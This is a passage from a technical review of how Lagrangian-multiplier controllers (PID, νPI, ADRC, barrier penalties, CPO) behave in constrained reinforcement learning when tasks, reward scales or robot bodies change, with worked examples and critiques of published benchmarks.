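The controller's gains have units of reward per cost, so they suit only one scale of reward. Suppose a new task pays ten times as much. Then:

10J − λJ_C = 10(J − (λ/10)J_C)

When rewards are multiplied by ten, each unit of λ has a tenth of its former effect, so learning proceeds as if every gain were a tenth as large. Consistent with this, training looked the same in experiments with K_I = 0.1 and tenfold rewards, K_I = 0.01 and normal rewards, and K_I = 0.001 and rewards scaled down to a tenth.

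To remove this dependence, Stooke and colleagues multiplied the cost gradient by the ratio of the two gradients' lengths:

β = ‖∇J‖ / ‖∇J_C‖

∇L = (1 − u)∇J − uβ∇J_C

The effective penalty per unit of cost is now λβ. If all rewards grow tenfold, ∇J and β do too, so the penalty rises tenfold without any change in λ. On PointGoal1, with K_I = 10⁻³ and K_P = 0.1, this weighting produced the nearly identical curves for ρ = 0.1, 1 and 10 mentioned in the first section. It also worked on DoggoGoal2. Another version of β, based on how much each objective would change the agent's behaviour, was also effective but gave less uniform results.

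The weighting also moves λ* towards 1. At the best policy on the limit, no small change to the policy can increase reward without increasing cost, so ∇J equals the unweighted λ* times ∇J_C. The ratio β then equals the unweighted λ*, so the penalty coefficient λβ is correct when λ = 1. Stooke and colleagues called 1 the obvious starting value for λ with this weighting, although they started at 0.

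The weighting could make a large difference for an agent that moves between tasks with different reward scales. Suppose K_I = 10⁻³, λ* = 1 on the first task, and the rewards then grow tenfold. Without the weighting, λ must rise from 1 to 10, so by the summation identity the net violation is 9/0.001 = 9,000. With the weighting, λ starts and ends at 1, so the net violation is zero. Some positive violation is still likely at first, because the code averages β over time, keeping 90% of the old value at each iteration. After a tenfold jump, β takes 21 iterations to come within 10% of its new value.

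Switching from a high-reward task to a low-reward one wastes time instead, because the agent is too cautious until λ falls. Without the weighting, λ has to fall from 10 to 1. With a limit of 25, the integral term can lower λ by at most 0.025 per iteration, so on its own it would need at least 360 iterations, or nearly 5 million time steps.

The weighting is less reliable when the new task changes what the agent must do, not just the scale of its reward. The argument for λ* = 1 depends on accurate gradients, but noise lengthens the estimated reward and cost gradients by different amounts. When only the reward scale changes, the noise in the reward gradient scales with the signal, so β still changes by the right factor. When the agent must take a new route past different obstacles, the signal and the noise can change by different factors, so β may not.

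### The controller's memory at a task switch

Stooke and colleagues started every experiment from a randomly initialised agent. Goals moved within episodes, and two tasks had their limits raised, but no run changed the reward, the robot's dynamics or the definition of cost, and none tightened the limit. They compared reward scales in separate runs. Ray and colleagues had already proposed two suitable experiments: training an agent in one task and then moving it to another with the same safety requirements, or keeping the task and changing the safety requirements. The PID study ran neither in full, so its controller's behaviour at such a switch has to be inferred from the update rule.

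If the designer carries everything over to the new task, the proportional and derivative terms change how the violations develop over time but not their net total, as in the worked example. An increase of 1 in λ* leads to a net violation of 1,000 at K_I = 10⁻³, or 10 at K_I = 10⁻¹.

The controller also reacts later than the five-line version suggests. Each copy of the task advances 128 steps per iteration, so a 1,000-step episode spans almost eight iterations. Unless the designer restarts all the copies at the switch, the first episodes to finish after it consist mostly of experience from the old task. Smoothing delays the reaction further. If a worn wheel suddenly raises the cost by 25, the smoothed violation in the proportional term takes 14 iterations to reach half of that, even with perfect measurements.

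When the new task is easier, the proportional term can lower λ quickly while most of the integral term remains, which dual ascent can't do. Suppose the integral term contributes 2 to λ, K_P is 0.25, and the cost settles at 10 below the limit. The proportional term then approaches −2.5, which brings λ to zero and removes the penalty that was making the agent unnecessarily cautious. The integral term shrinks by only 0.01 per iteration at K_I = 10⁻³, so if the hard task returns after 50 iterations, 1.5 of the original 2 remains. The dual restarts described earlier would also have brought λ to zero, but λ would then have had to build up again from zero when the hard task returned.

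Changing the limit does not directly affect the derivative term, because line 2 compares costs rather than violations. If it compared violations, tightening the limit from 25 to 10 would suddenly increase the measured violation by 15, even though the robot's behavior had not changed.

Resetting the controller is riskier, because the stored previous cost also returns to zero. Suppose the robot's cost is a steady 25 before and after the reset. The controller first compares 25 with 0 and registers an increase of 25 that never happened. With K_D = 1, this false derivative signal alone sets λ to 25 and u to 0.96. In the five-line version, the false signal disappears after one iteration.

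Smoothing and delay prolong it considerably. The OmniSafe code starts both its smoothed cost and its list of past costs at zero, so a newly created controller has the same flaw. With the smoothing and delay that Stooke and colleagues used, and a steady cost c, the false signal at iteration k is:

∂ₖ = c(1 − 0.9ᵏ) for k ≤ 15

∂ₖ = c(1 − 0.9¹⁵) × 0.9ᵏ⁻¹⁵ for k > 15

It peaks at 0.79c in iteration 15 and sums to 15c, fifteen times the total in the simple version. For c = 25 and K_D = 1, it adds almost 20 to λ at its peak and stays above 1 until iteration 43, more than half a million time steps after the reset. In practice the cost would not stay at 25, because such a strong penalty would make the agent more cautious and shorten the signal.

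This caution can make a reset look safer than it is. While the false signal holds the cost below the limit, the cut-off keeps I at zero, so the controller gets no closer to the multiplier that the new task needs. Once the signal fades, I has to grow from zero, and the agent still accumulates a net violation of λ*/K_I. An evaluation that stopped after the first 40 iterations could miss most of this violation.

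The designer can prevent the false signal by setting the smoothed cost and all stored past costs to the first cost measured in the new task, so that ∂ starts at zero. This also hides any real increase that the switch caused. After damage to a wheel, the old costs are still a valid baseline, and keeping them lets the derivative term respond to the extra collisions. If the switch changes what counts as a cost, the old values are no longer comparable and the designer should replace them.

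For a warm start, the correct initial value of the integral I also depends on the implementation. The published algorithm sums the violations in I and then multiplies the sum by K_I, so starting λ at 2 with K_I = 10⁻³ requires setting I to 2,000. OmniSafe multiplies each violation by K_I before adding it to I, so I should start at 2. If a designer raises K_I from 10⁻³ to 10⁻² at the task switch, the integral part of λ immediately grows tenfold in the published algorithm, while in OmniSafe the increase changes only the weight given to later violations.

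## Controllers that prevent windup and estimate disturbances

The integral term can reach a harmful value before any task switch. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated game characters to reach a goal while obeying limits on their behaviour. In one experiment, the character had to avoid touching the ground, which was impossible. After 7.5 million steps, they replaced this constraint with a feasible one for the last 2.5 million. The multiplier kept growing under the impossible constraint, the critic's error diverged, and performance collapsed.

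Control engineers call this windup. The controller keeps accumulating an error that it can't correct, and the accumulated total delays its response once correction becomes possible. In their published settings, Roy and colleagues updated the multiplier every 2,000 steps with Adam, an adaptive optimiser, at a learning rate of 0.03. Adam moves a parameter by about the learning rate at each update while the error keeps the same sign. If the failing run used these settings, its 3,750 updates on the impossible constraint would have taken λ to about 112, and the remaining 1,250 updates could have lowered it by only about 37.

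### An inflated multiplier in the next task

Suppose the delivery robot from the worked example is doing task B, with λ = 4 and η = 0.1, when a fault fixes its cost at 2 whatever its speed. The limit is 1, so λ rises by 0.1 per iteration and reaches 54 after 500 iterations. After a mechanic repairs the robot, the right multiplier is 4 again, but λ is so high that the robot stands still for 491 iterations while λ falls.

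A worse fault would raise λ faster, but λ would still fall by only 0.1 per iteration. If the fault had fixed the cost at 4, λ would have reached 154 and the robot would have stood still for 1,491 iterations. Dividing the objective by 1 + λ doesn't help, because at λ = 54 the reward still gets less than 2% of the weight.

### Normalising the multipliers

Roy and colleagues prevented the collapse by passing the multipliers through a softmax, a function that turns any set of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. With a single constraint, the weight on cost is:

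w = exp(z) / (exp(a₀) + exp(z))

The reward gets the remaining weight, 1 − w. The algorithm learns z, and a₀ is constant. In the same experiment, this version kept both the multiplier and the critic's error bounded.

With a₀ = 0, w is the same as the weight λ/(1 + λ) that Stooke and colleagues used, if z is the logarithm of λ. The difference is that the violations now move z, and they move it less and less as w approaches 1. Under plain gradient steps, z changes at the rate ηw(1 − w)(J_C − d), which means that the quantity

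F = exp(z) + 2z − exp(−z)

changes at the rate η(J_C − d). F is therefore an ordinary running total of violations. If it climbs from 0 to 50, the weight on cost goes from 50% to 97.7%, and the agent has to build up just as much slack to bring the weight back down. Adam alters these speeds, but the calculation suggests that normalisation mainly protects the learning process from huge updates. An agent that has spent a long time on an impossible constraint may still be far too cautious in its next task.

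Their algorithm also estimates the violation from only the latest 2,000 transitions, because frequent multiplier updates based on older data had caused large overshoots. This would help at a task switch, since older data would describe the previous task.

### Feeding the cut-off back into the integrator

The integral can also wind up in the negative direction. Suppose the delivery robot's controller clips λ at zero but lets the integral behind it go negative. The robot has a slack of 0.5 in the easy task, so after 1,000 iterations with λ at zero, the integral has fallen to −50. When task B returns, the robot drives at full speed with no penalty for 125 iterations while the integral climbs back to zero. The total violation is 540, compared with 40 if the integral had stopped at zero.

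Centorrino, Hoteit and colleagues (2026), in *SPPID*, treat this problem for constrained optimisation in general. Their controller for a limit has an internal state ξ and an output μ, which serves as the multiplier:

μ = max(0, ξ + k_P(J_C − d))

dξ/dt = k_I(μ − ξ)

While μ is positive, the second equation reduces to dξ/dt = k_I k_P(J_C − d), which is ordinary integration. When the cut-off holds μ at zero, the equation becomes dξ/dt = −k_I ξ, so ξ decays towards zero without crossing it. Control engineers call this technique back-calculation.

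Dual ascent and the PID controller of Stooke and colleagues already stop the integral at zero, which also prevents downward windup. The two remedies differ in how long they retain a positive multiplier. When the slack is s, an integral with a simple cut-off falls at the rate k_I k_P s until it reaches zero, whereas ξ falls at k_I times the smaller of ξ and k_P s. With k_P = 3, k_I = 1/30, s = 0.5 and a starting value of 1.5, the penalty is zero from the start in both cases. After 30 time units, the simple integral has also reached zero, but ξ is still 0.55. If a demanding task then returns, this remainder reduces the net violation by 5.5.

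For convex problems whose constraints can all be satisfied with a margin, Centorrino and colleagues prove that the controller converges to a solution from any starting point and for any positive gains. If the objective is also strictly convex and the active constraints are independent of one another, the solution and its multiplier are unique. Their controller has no derivative term for limits J_C ≤ d. The derivative would depend on how fast the policy is changing, which depends on μ, and the cut-off makes this circular dependence hard to resolve. They leave this as an open problem, so their proofs do not cover the full PID controller from Safety Gym.

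The proofs also don't cover a constraint that can't be satisfied. In that case μ stays positive, the controller integrates as usual, and ξ grows for as long as the violation lasts. The same feedback could handle this if the designer also capped μ, say at 10. Once μ reached the cap, ξ would settle at 10. With the cap but no feedback, ξ would keep growing.

### Averaging the violations

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, worried about upward windup. With a tight limit and an unsafe initial policy, they noted, the integral rises very fast. They replaced the sum with a weighted average:

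I ← I + w(Δ − I)

Here Δ is the current violation and w is a constant between 0 and 1. The term I cannot exceed the largest violation so far, and the influence of old violations on it decays exponentially, so an impossible constraint has no lasting effect.

The drawback is a constant violation, because this average, unlike a true integral, decays to zero when the violation does. At steady state, I equals Δ, so λ = (K_P + K_I)Δ, and holding λ at λ* requires a violation of λ*/(K_P + K_I). With λ* = 4 and gains that sum to 10, the agent would permanently exceed its limit by 0.4.

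The paper's pseudocode has a different update, I ← I + w·max(0, Δ − I), under which I never falls. An agent trained this way would keep the increase in I from the worst part of one task through all later tasks. On two Safety Gym tasks, the full method exceeded the limit less often during training than five alternatives did, but it also changed the critics and how the agent explored, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the average itself.

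### νPI and momentum

νPI is the PI controller with a smoothed proportional term that Sohrabi and colleagues used in their fairness experiment. Each update has three steps:

1. Measure the violation eₜ.
2. Update its moving average: ξₜ = νξₜ₋₁ + (1 − ν)eₜ.
3. Set λₜ₊₁ = λ₀ + κ_P ξₜ + κ_I(e₀ + … + eₜ), and cut off at zero.

A warm start is easy here because λ₀ appears in the formula. An equivalent version updates the last multiplier instead of recomputing it:

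λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + κ_I eₜ + κ_P(ξₜ − ξₜ₋₁)

The two versions are equivalent only until the cut-off acts. In the second, each step starts from the multiplier after the cut-off, so slack can't build up below zero. In the first, the sum can keep falling while the cut-off holds the multiplier at zero, as in the example of the robot with an integral of −50.

The second version also shows where the negative proportional gain of momentum comes from. Polyak momentum, the classic form, keeps a running total mₜ = βmₜ₋₁ + eₜ and adds αmₜ to the multiplier. Matching terms gives ν = β and:

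κ_I = α/(1 − β)

κ_P = −αβ/(1 − β)²

The common choice of β = 0.9 and α = 0.01 gives κ_I = 0.1 and κ_P = −0.9, and the negative κ_P lowers the penalty when the violation is high. A negative β would make κ_P positive, but it would also make ν negative, and the average would amplify noise instead of smoothing it. With νPI, the designer can make both κ_P and ν positive.

Sohrabi and colleagues compared νPI with common optimisers on a support vector machine, a classifier with one constraint for each training example. They tuned each method to get as close as possible to the optimal multipliers after 5,000 steps, and only νPI converged to them. All the methods classified the training data perfectly, so accuracy did not distinguish them. When they trained a neural network under a sparsity constraint, plain dual ascent let the multiplier grow too large and made the network much sparser than required,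 while νPI removed the overshoot. These tasks did not change during training. νPI's accumulated sum of violations would still keep growing if a constraint were impossible to satisfy.

### Estimating the disturbance

The controllers so far wait for violations to accumulate. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, try to estimate what is pushing the cost up and cancel it. They borrow active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which lumps everything the designer cannot model into a single unknown, the disturbance f. Writing y for the expected cost, they assume:

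y″ = f − λ

The disturbance includes the agent's pursuit of reward, sampling noise and any error in this crude model. When the cost is steady, y″ = 0 and f = λ, so a good estimate of f is also an estimate of the multiplier required for the task.

An observer, a small auxiliary calculation, produces the estimate from the trend in cost and the multiplier already applied:

f̂ = ξ + ωy′

dξ/dt = −ωξ − ω²y′ + ωλ

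Combining these with the model gives df̂/dt = ω(f − f̂). The estimate f̂ therefore moves towards the true disturbance f at a speed set by the observer gain ω, even though nobody measures f directly.

The controller also replaces the fixed limit with a moving target r, which starts at the current cost and slides smoothly down to d. The multiplier is then:

λ = k₁(y − r) + k₂(y′ − r′) + f̂ − r″

The moving target avoids sudden jumps in λ, but it allows violations by design. If the cost starts 25 above the limit and is not initially changing, following the target exactly produces a total violation of 50/c, where c is the rate at which the target tightens. With the method's usual c of 0.1 and time counted in iterations, the total is 500.

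Substituting the observer into the formula for λ gives a PID controller that tracks r, with K_P = k₁ + ωk₂, K_I = ωk₁ and K_D = k₂ + ω. Once r has reached d, the summation identity from the worked example applies, so a change in λ* causes a net violation equal to that change divided by ωk₁. The observer is therefore a way to choose the three PID gains together. It also adds the moving target r and a rule that adjusts ω during training.

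Zhang and colleagues describe PID control as a special case of their method. But the gains of their PID baseline (K_P = 0.1, K_I = 0.01, K_D = 0.01) fit the method only if its parameter k₂ is negative, which their stability results exclude. In their model, a PID controller is stable only if K_P K_D exceeds K_I, and the baseline fails this condition because its K_P K_D is only 0.001. Real training differs from the model, but the baseline may have been poorly tuned.

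### Results and sensitivity to the gains

They tested the method on twelve robot tasks with four learning algorithms, five random seeds and a cost limit of 25. The largest reductions they report are 74% in the violation rate (the share of training episodes over the limit), 89% in the size of violations and 67% in average cost. With PPO on the CarButton task, 89.77% of episodes exceeded the limit under dual ascent, 85.09% under PID control and 50.16% under ADRC. But with DDPG, an algorithm that also learns from old data, ADRC did worse than dual ascent on RacecarButton, with a violation rate of 85.18% compared with 75.88%.

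Part of ADRC's benefit came from keeping cost well below the limit. On a one-legged hopper trained with TRPO, a relative of PPO, ADRC cut the violation rate during training from 39.33% under PID control to 0.93%. But average reward fell from 1,448 to 1,081, and average cost was 12, less than half the limit. ADRC's final policies looked better than PID's, with a reward of 1,384 against 1,038.

With PPO on the RacecarGoal task, the violation rate rose from 33.08% to 65.40% when one of two components, the moving target or the adjustable ω, was removed, and to 54.08% when the other was. The paper is inconsistent about which figure belongs to which component, so it is unclear which matters more.

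Zhang and colleagues also argue that PID control is too sensitive to its gains. When they varied the derivative gain on the CarPush task, PPO's violation rate ranged from 50.55% to 99.80%. They separately varied k₁ in their own controller on the same task.

| Value of the gain | PID, varying K_D | ADRC, varying k₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.55% | 86.08% |
| 0.1 | 66.00% | 16.25% |
| 0.01 | 67.28% | 42.83% |
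| 0.001 | 99.80% | not tested |

The PID result depends heavily on its last row. Dual ascent, which has no derivative term, had a violation rate of 46.43% on this task, so a small K_D can hardly explain the 99.80% rate on its own. An unlucky or unstable run is at least as likely an explanation. The paper gives no spread for these figures, and dual ascent's violation rates on CarPush had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points in the main comparison. ADRC was no less sensitive to tuning, doing worse than both dual ascent and the standard PID setting at k₁ = 1 but far better than either at k₁ = 0.1.

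### Whether a task switch is a disturbance of the right kind

The guarantees for ADRC assume that f changes continuously and no faster than some rate L. The error in f̂ then eventually stays within L/ω. If k₂² is at least 4k₁, the cost ends up within L/(ωk₁) of the target, and the same bound applies to the long-run average violation. The default gains (k₁ = 0.1, k₂ = 0.01) are far from meeting that condition. With these gains, the model is almost undamped and the bound on the cost is about forty times as wide.

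Zhang and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that PPO and TRPO limit how much each update can change the policy, which limits how fast the cost can change. This argument applies only to cost changes that come from the policy. When a wheel wears out suddenly or the designer redefines the cost, J_C jumps, and no finite L satisfies the assumption. A change of reward fits the theory better because it affects the cost only through the policy.

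The theory still describes the recovery from a single jump if the designer treats the moment after the switch as a new starting point, with a large initial error in f̂ that shrinks exponentially. The size of the first burst depends on the size of the jump, which the theory doesn't limit. None of the experiments included a task switch.

By the time the task switches, the moving target has settled at d, so it smooths nothing unless the designer restarts it from the new cost, and restarting it again permits violations. The rule for ω is also fragile because it uses the largest ratio so far between changes in the cost's curvature and changes in the cost. Just after a jump, the cost may barely change between iterations while its measured curvature is still changing sharply, which makes the ratio very large. If the maximum covers all of training, one switch could leave ω, and therefore all three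 PID gains, too high from then on.

### Penalties that act before the limit

All of these controllers derive λ at least partly from past costs. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, drop the learned multiplier and subtract a barrier from the objective, a penalty that grows as the cost approaches the limit. Its slope acts as the multiplier. With slack s = d − J_C and a constant τ:

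λ = 1/(τs) if s ≥ 1/τ²

λ = τ otherwise

The penalty is small far from the limit, rises steeply near it and stops at τ. It depends only on the current policy's estimated cost, so it has no memory that could wind up or delay its response to a new task.

In the delivery example with τ = 5, the robot settles at a speed of 0.83 in task A, where λ is 1.17. When task B begins, the robot speeds up and λ rises as the slack shrinks, until the speed settles at 0.95 and λ at 4.05. If the robot follows the exact gradient in small steps, it never exceeds the limit, whereas dual ascent with carry-over produced a total violation of 30. In exchange, the robot loses about 0.19 of reward per iteration in task A and 0.20 in task B. Yang and colleagues prove a general bound on this loss of 1/τ per constraint, plus a term for an exploration bonus that they add near the limit.

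The constant τ has to exceed the λ* of every task. With τ = 2, the penalty in task B could never go above 2, and the robot would drive at speed 3 indefinitely. A large τ avoids this but confines the penalty's rise to a narrow band next to the limit, where noisy cost estimates would make λ fluctuate sharply. The barrier can't prevent a violation when a change in dynamics immediately pushes the cost past the limit, but it applies its full penalty at the next policy update.

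Yang and colleagues also state that their method has less cumulative violation than Lagrangian methods, by a margin that grows without bound. That can be true only if slack counts as negative violation. In the delivery example, dual ascent's cumulative positive violation stops growing at about 30, so no method can improve on it by more than that.

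## Robots that are damaged, repaired and given new tasks

In *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control*, Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2025) removed the legs of simulated robots partway through training and later put them back, while the agent kept learning. They chose such drastic damage because a single policy could handle milder changes, such as a different mass or friction. Their main safe method was constrained policy optimization (CPO), which doesn't adjust a multiplier gradually. A larger benchmark in 2026 added PPO under dual ascent (PPO-Lagrangian) and PPO under the PID controller of Stooke and colleagues. Both were trained through actual task switches.

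### Two runners and an arm

The benchmark uses two robots: the HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner that loses its front or back leg, and the four-legged Ant, which loses both front legs or both back legs. Training lasts 8 million steps, and the task changes every million. Each robot starts undamaged and is repaired every second or third task, so it is intact for four of the eight tasks. It earns reward for running forward, and each time step above a set speed (2.6222 metres per second for the Ant) adds 1 to the cost. The speed threshold and the cost limit of 25 never change, so λ* changes only because the robot's body changes.

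In the third environment, a robotic arm closes a faucet, pushes a button and shuts a drawer, then repeats the sequence, switching tasks every two million steps. A coffee mug stands between the arm and its target. The cost at each step is the mug's tilt in degrees, which is 90 when the mug lies flat. Each switch changes the reward and the object the arm must move, but the rule about the mug stays the same.

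Forgetting affects the constraint cost differently in the two settings. It makes a running robot slow and therefore safe, but it may cause an arm to knock over the mug it had learned to reach past.

The table gives averages over five random seeds and all tasks in each environment, with standard deviations for the costs.

| Environment | Measure | PPO without a constraint | PPO-Lagrangian | PID version | CPO |
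|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Total cost | 7,368 ± 2,759 | 831 ± 453 | 577 ± 281 | 496 ± 110 |
| HalfCheetah | Final reward | 2,079 | 1,554 | 1,488 | 1,536 |
| Ant | Total cost | 9,181 ± 3,031 | 1,010 ± 369 | 801 ± 83 | 886 ± 86 |
| Ant | Final reward | 3,282 | 2,676 | 2,689 | 2,709 |
| Arm | Total cost | 112,210 ± 245,724 | 55,758 ± 97,359 | 18,057 ± 20,716 | 68,818 ± 92,071 |
| Arm | Success rate | 89% | 12% | 1% | 85% |

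On the two runners, the PID version incurred 31% and 21% less cost than PPO-Lagrangian, with similar rewards. Its runs also varied less, with a total cost of 842 ± 39 on the undamaged Ant, compared with 1,019 ± 236 for PPO-Lagrangian. Better damping should produce these results, and they agree with the SafePO documentation, which describes the PID version as more stable than dual ascent on tasks that do not change.

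But five runs are few for differences of this size, and the methods differed in more than the controller. On the Ant, for example, the PID version used a network with 128 neurons per layer and PPO-Lagrangian used one with 64. The benchmark also tuned each safe method on the first task alone, scoring it by final reward minus final cost, so the tuning did not favor settings that recovered quickly after a switch.

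CPO's results depend heavily on such settings. On the HalfCheetah without its front leg, its total cost was 630 in the 2025 study and 39 in the 2026 benchmark. That gap is far larger than any between the three safe methods on the same task in 2026. CPO's figures for the Ant are identical in the two studies apart from rounding, so they presumably come from the same runs and aren't a replication.

### Why the arm stopped doing its job

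The PID version's low cost on the arm tasks is hard to credit to the controller. The arm pushed the button in 3% of attempts and almost never closed the faucet or the drawer, so it probably avoided the mug because it stayed away from its targets. CPO incurred almost four times the cost but succeeded 85% of the time.

PPO-Lagrangian did poorly on both counts. Most of its cost came from the button task, where its total was 121,709, compared with 8,388 for CPO. Even so, it succeeded in only 28% of attempts at that task. The standard deviation of 146,814 suggests that a few bad runs account for much of the total.

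The cost limit may explain much of this. The benchmark set it at 25 on the grounds that a tilt of 25 degrees is tolerable. But the implementation in SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods* compares the limit with the total cost of an episode. An arm episode has 500 steps, so a constant tilt of 25 degrees would add up to 12,500. If the benchmark kept SafePO's comparison, its limit was 500 times stricter than intended, and a mug lying flat for a single step would exceed it.

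Under such a limit, λ would rise for most of training, much as it did under the impossible constraint in Roy and colleagues' experiment, but at very different speeds in the two methods. SafePO updates PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier with Adam, so at the benchmark's step size of 0.032, λ gains roughly 0.03 per update no matter how far the agent exceeds the limit.

A PID controller has no similar mechanism to slow the growth of λ. Suppose the mug lies flat for 400 steps in one episode out of ten. The average cost is then 3,600, and a proportional gain of 0.1 would push λ towards 357, leaving less than 0.3% of the weight on reward. The benchmark does not list its PID gains, and the code may cap λ, so this is only a plausible explanation of why the PID version neglected the tasks more completely than PPO-Lagrangian did. It would also fit CPO's success, since CPO keeps no record of earlier excess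 cost and can return to pursuing reward after any batch in which the mug stays upright.

### What the totals leave out

The benchmark defines total cost as the sum of the costs at every training step in a task, divided by the number of visits to that task. A million steps contain about 1,000 episodes of the usual length, so if the definition is taken literally, a limit of 25 per episode allows a total of 25,000. Unconstrained PPO had a total of 20,007 on the undamaged HalfCheetah, so it would have met the limit on average, even though nothing discouraged it from speeding.

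More likely, the total is a sum of episode costs that the software logged at intervals. If it logged one average every 20,000 steps, a robot exactly at the limit would have a total of 1,250 per task. PPO-Lagrangian's 1,611 on the undamaged HalfCheetah would then be above the limit and the PID version's 1,075 below it. Without knowing the interval, we can use the totals to rank the methods but not to tell whether any of them met the limit.

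The totals also can't show when the violations happened. They count costs within the limit the same as costs above it. The figure for the undamaged robot averages the periods after its three repairs with its first million steps, when it was learning to run from scratch, so it could hide a short burst of violations after a repair. On the arm, CPO's cost spiked each time the button task began, yet that task has by far the lowest of CPO's three totals.

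### Violations at the start of a task

The training curves are more informative. The benchmark reports that violations rise at the start of a new task for all three methods whose curves it discusses, although the safety rule stays the same. None of the three learns a multiplier by dual ascent. The first is CPO. The second does not penalize cost and uses elastic weight consolidation, which discourages changes to network weights that mattered in earlier tasks. The third adds a fixed penalty of 5 per unit of cost to the second.

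The rise in these three methods therefore cannot come from dual lag. The fixed-penalty method still had the lowest total cost on both runners, at 393 and 312. This does not make a fixed penalty better in general. A fixed penalty discourages even cost that the limit permits, and the method succeeded in only 14% of attempts on the arm.

CPO's cost jumped when the arm first switched from the faucet to the button. It jumped again when the arm returned to the button, even though the agent had already trained on that task for two million steps. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes instability in Lagrangian methods to a multiplier that lags behind the policy. A lagging multiplier can't explain CPO's spikes, because CPO solves for its multiplier anew at each policy update.

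### A multiplier without memory

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, designed CPO to enforce the limit at every update rather than only at the end of training. Around the current policy, CPO treats reward and cost as straight lines and looks for the parameter change x that solves:

maximise g·x subject to c + b·x ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ

Here g and b are the gradients of reward and cost, and c = J_C − d is the current violation. The last condition defines a trust region, which limits how far one update can change the agent's behaviour. The matrix H measures how strongly each combination of parameters affects that behaviour.

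This small problem has its own multipliers, one for the cost and one, q, for the trust region. With a single cost and both conditions in force, solving it gives:

λ = max(0, (r + qc)/S), where r = gᵀH⁻¹b and S = bᵀH⁻¹b

The formula does not use earlier values of λ. At the best policy whose cost equals the limit, c is zero and g equals λ* times b, so the formula returns λ* directly. If no change within the trust region can bring the cost down to the limit, CPO ignores reward for that update and takes a step to reduce cost.

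The simplest remaining explanation for the spikes is an outdated policy. After a switch, the agent collects its first batch of experience with the policy it learned for the faucet, and no rule for choosing λ can change that policy's behavior before the first update. CPO's success rate on the button task was on average 24 percentage points lower when the agent returned to it than when the agent had left, so the policy had drifted, although the drop varied widely between runs.

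The critics can prolong the problem because CPO uses them to estimate g and b, and at first they still predict the rewards and costs of the old task. The newly computed λ can therefore also be wrong, but this error comes from the critics and disappears as they learn. The trust region also slows recovery, so CPO may need many small updates to undo a dangerous behavior even when it is only reducing cost.

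CPO's guarantee leaves room for all this. Achiam and colleagues prove that after an update the expected cost is at most:

d + √(2δ)γε/(1 − γ)²

Here γ is the discount factor applied to later costs, and ε is the largest change in expected cost, in any state, from following the new policy for one step. With the benchmark's δ of 0.01 and a typical γ of 0.99, the bound is d + 1,400ε, which allows the cost to exceed d by a large amount after a single update. The bound also applies only to policies in the same environment, so it doesn't cover a sudden change of environment.

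Dual lag can still cause constraint violations. In one experiment, Achiam and colleagues rewarded an ant-like robot for running in a wide circle but required it to stay inside a narrower zone. They trained it with CPO and with dual ascent, using the same kind of trust region for both. Under dual ascent, the robot roughly met the limit until it learned to run, at around iteration 350. The multiplier needed to enforce the limit then rose faster than dual ascent could follow, and the cost spiked. CPO held the cost close to the limit.

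Dual lag is the likely cause of that spike, since the main difference was the rule for the multiplier. The benchmark has no such matched pair, because PPO-Lagrangian and CPO differ in their policy updates as well as their multipliers. The difference between their spikes would therefore not measure the lag.

### Did damage lower the multiplier?

The worked example suggests how dual lag could cause violations in the two runners, though this is an inference that the benchmark did not test. Damage slows the robot, its cost falls below the limit, and dual ascent lowers λ for as long as the cost stays there. The repair then restores the robot's speed while λ is still too low. The delivery robot's multiplier fell to zero in the same way during its undemanding task.

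The costs of PPO without a constraint show where this could happen. The HalfCheetah's total cost fell from 20,007 undamaged to 903 without the front leg and 1,196 without the back leg. A damaged HalfCheetah seldom runs fast enough to break the rule, so λ* is probably close to zero. The Ant's total cost fell only from 14,360 to 7,807 without the front legs and 5,376 without the back legs. The Ant still needs a substantial penalty when damaged, and its λ should fall less.

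If the explanation is right, repairs should cause more trouble for the HalfCheetah than for the Ant. PPO-Lagrangian's total cost fits this prediction. It was 1.9 times CPO's on the undamaged HalfCheetah but only 1.2 times on the undamaged Ant.

Forgetting could also produce this pattern. When the HalfCheetah trained with CPO returned to its undamaged body, its reward was 813 lower than just before the damage, compared with 284 lower for PPO-Lagrangian. The CPO robot may have broken the speed limit less because it had to learn to run again.

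λ also may not have fallen very far, because slack lowers it more slowly than a large excess raises it. Adam divides each update by the typical size of past errors, and with its usual settings, large errors keep that size high for a long time. If the typical size is 200, a slack of 20 lowers λ by about a tenth of the step size, or 0.0034 per update on the HalfCheetah. λ might then keep most of its value after a million steps with the damaged robot.

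The benchmark's appendix doesn't plot λ or state whether it was reset when the task switched, though it gives the update rules and step sizes for λ and plots reward, cost and success throughout training. The pseudocode for the benchmark's weight-consolidation methods creates the policy and critic once and clears only the recent experience when a new task starts. If the code for PPO-Lagrangian follows the same pattern, it carried λ over between tasks. If it reset λ to a default near zero, the repaired robot would have started with too small a penalty regardless of what happened while it was damaged.

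Recording λ would answer the question most directly. An experimenter could also vary how long the robot stays damaged. If slack in the constraint lowers λ, a longer period of damage should lead to more violations after the repair, up to the point where λ reaches zero. In another run, the experimenter could freeze λ at its pre-damage value until the repair. Any remaining burst of violations would then come mainly from the policy and the critics.

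The timing of the violations would also help identify their cause. A violation in the first batch after a switch comes from applying the old policy in new circumstances. If the cost starts within the limit and climbs over the following updates, the agent is learning under a penalty that is too low.

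## Starting the multiplier when offline training gives way to online training

The damaged-robot benchmark did not report λ, so nobody can tell how much of each burst of violations came from the multiplier's value at the switch. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) varied that value directly in *MARVEL*. They trained a policy on recorded data, let it continue learning in the environment, and compared starting λ at zero with starting it near the right value. The same four researchers revised the work as *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (2026).

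### From recorded data to live training

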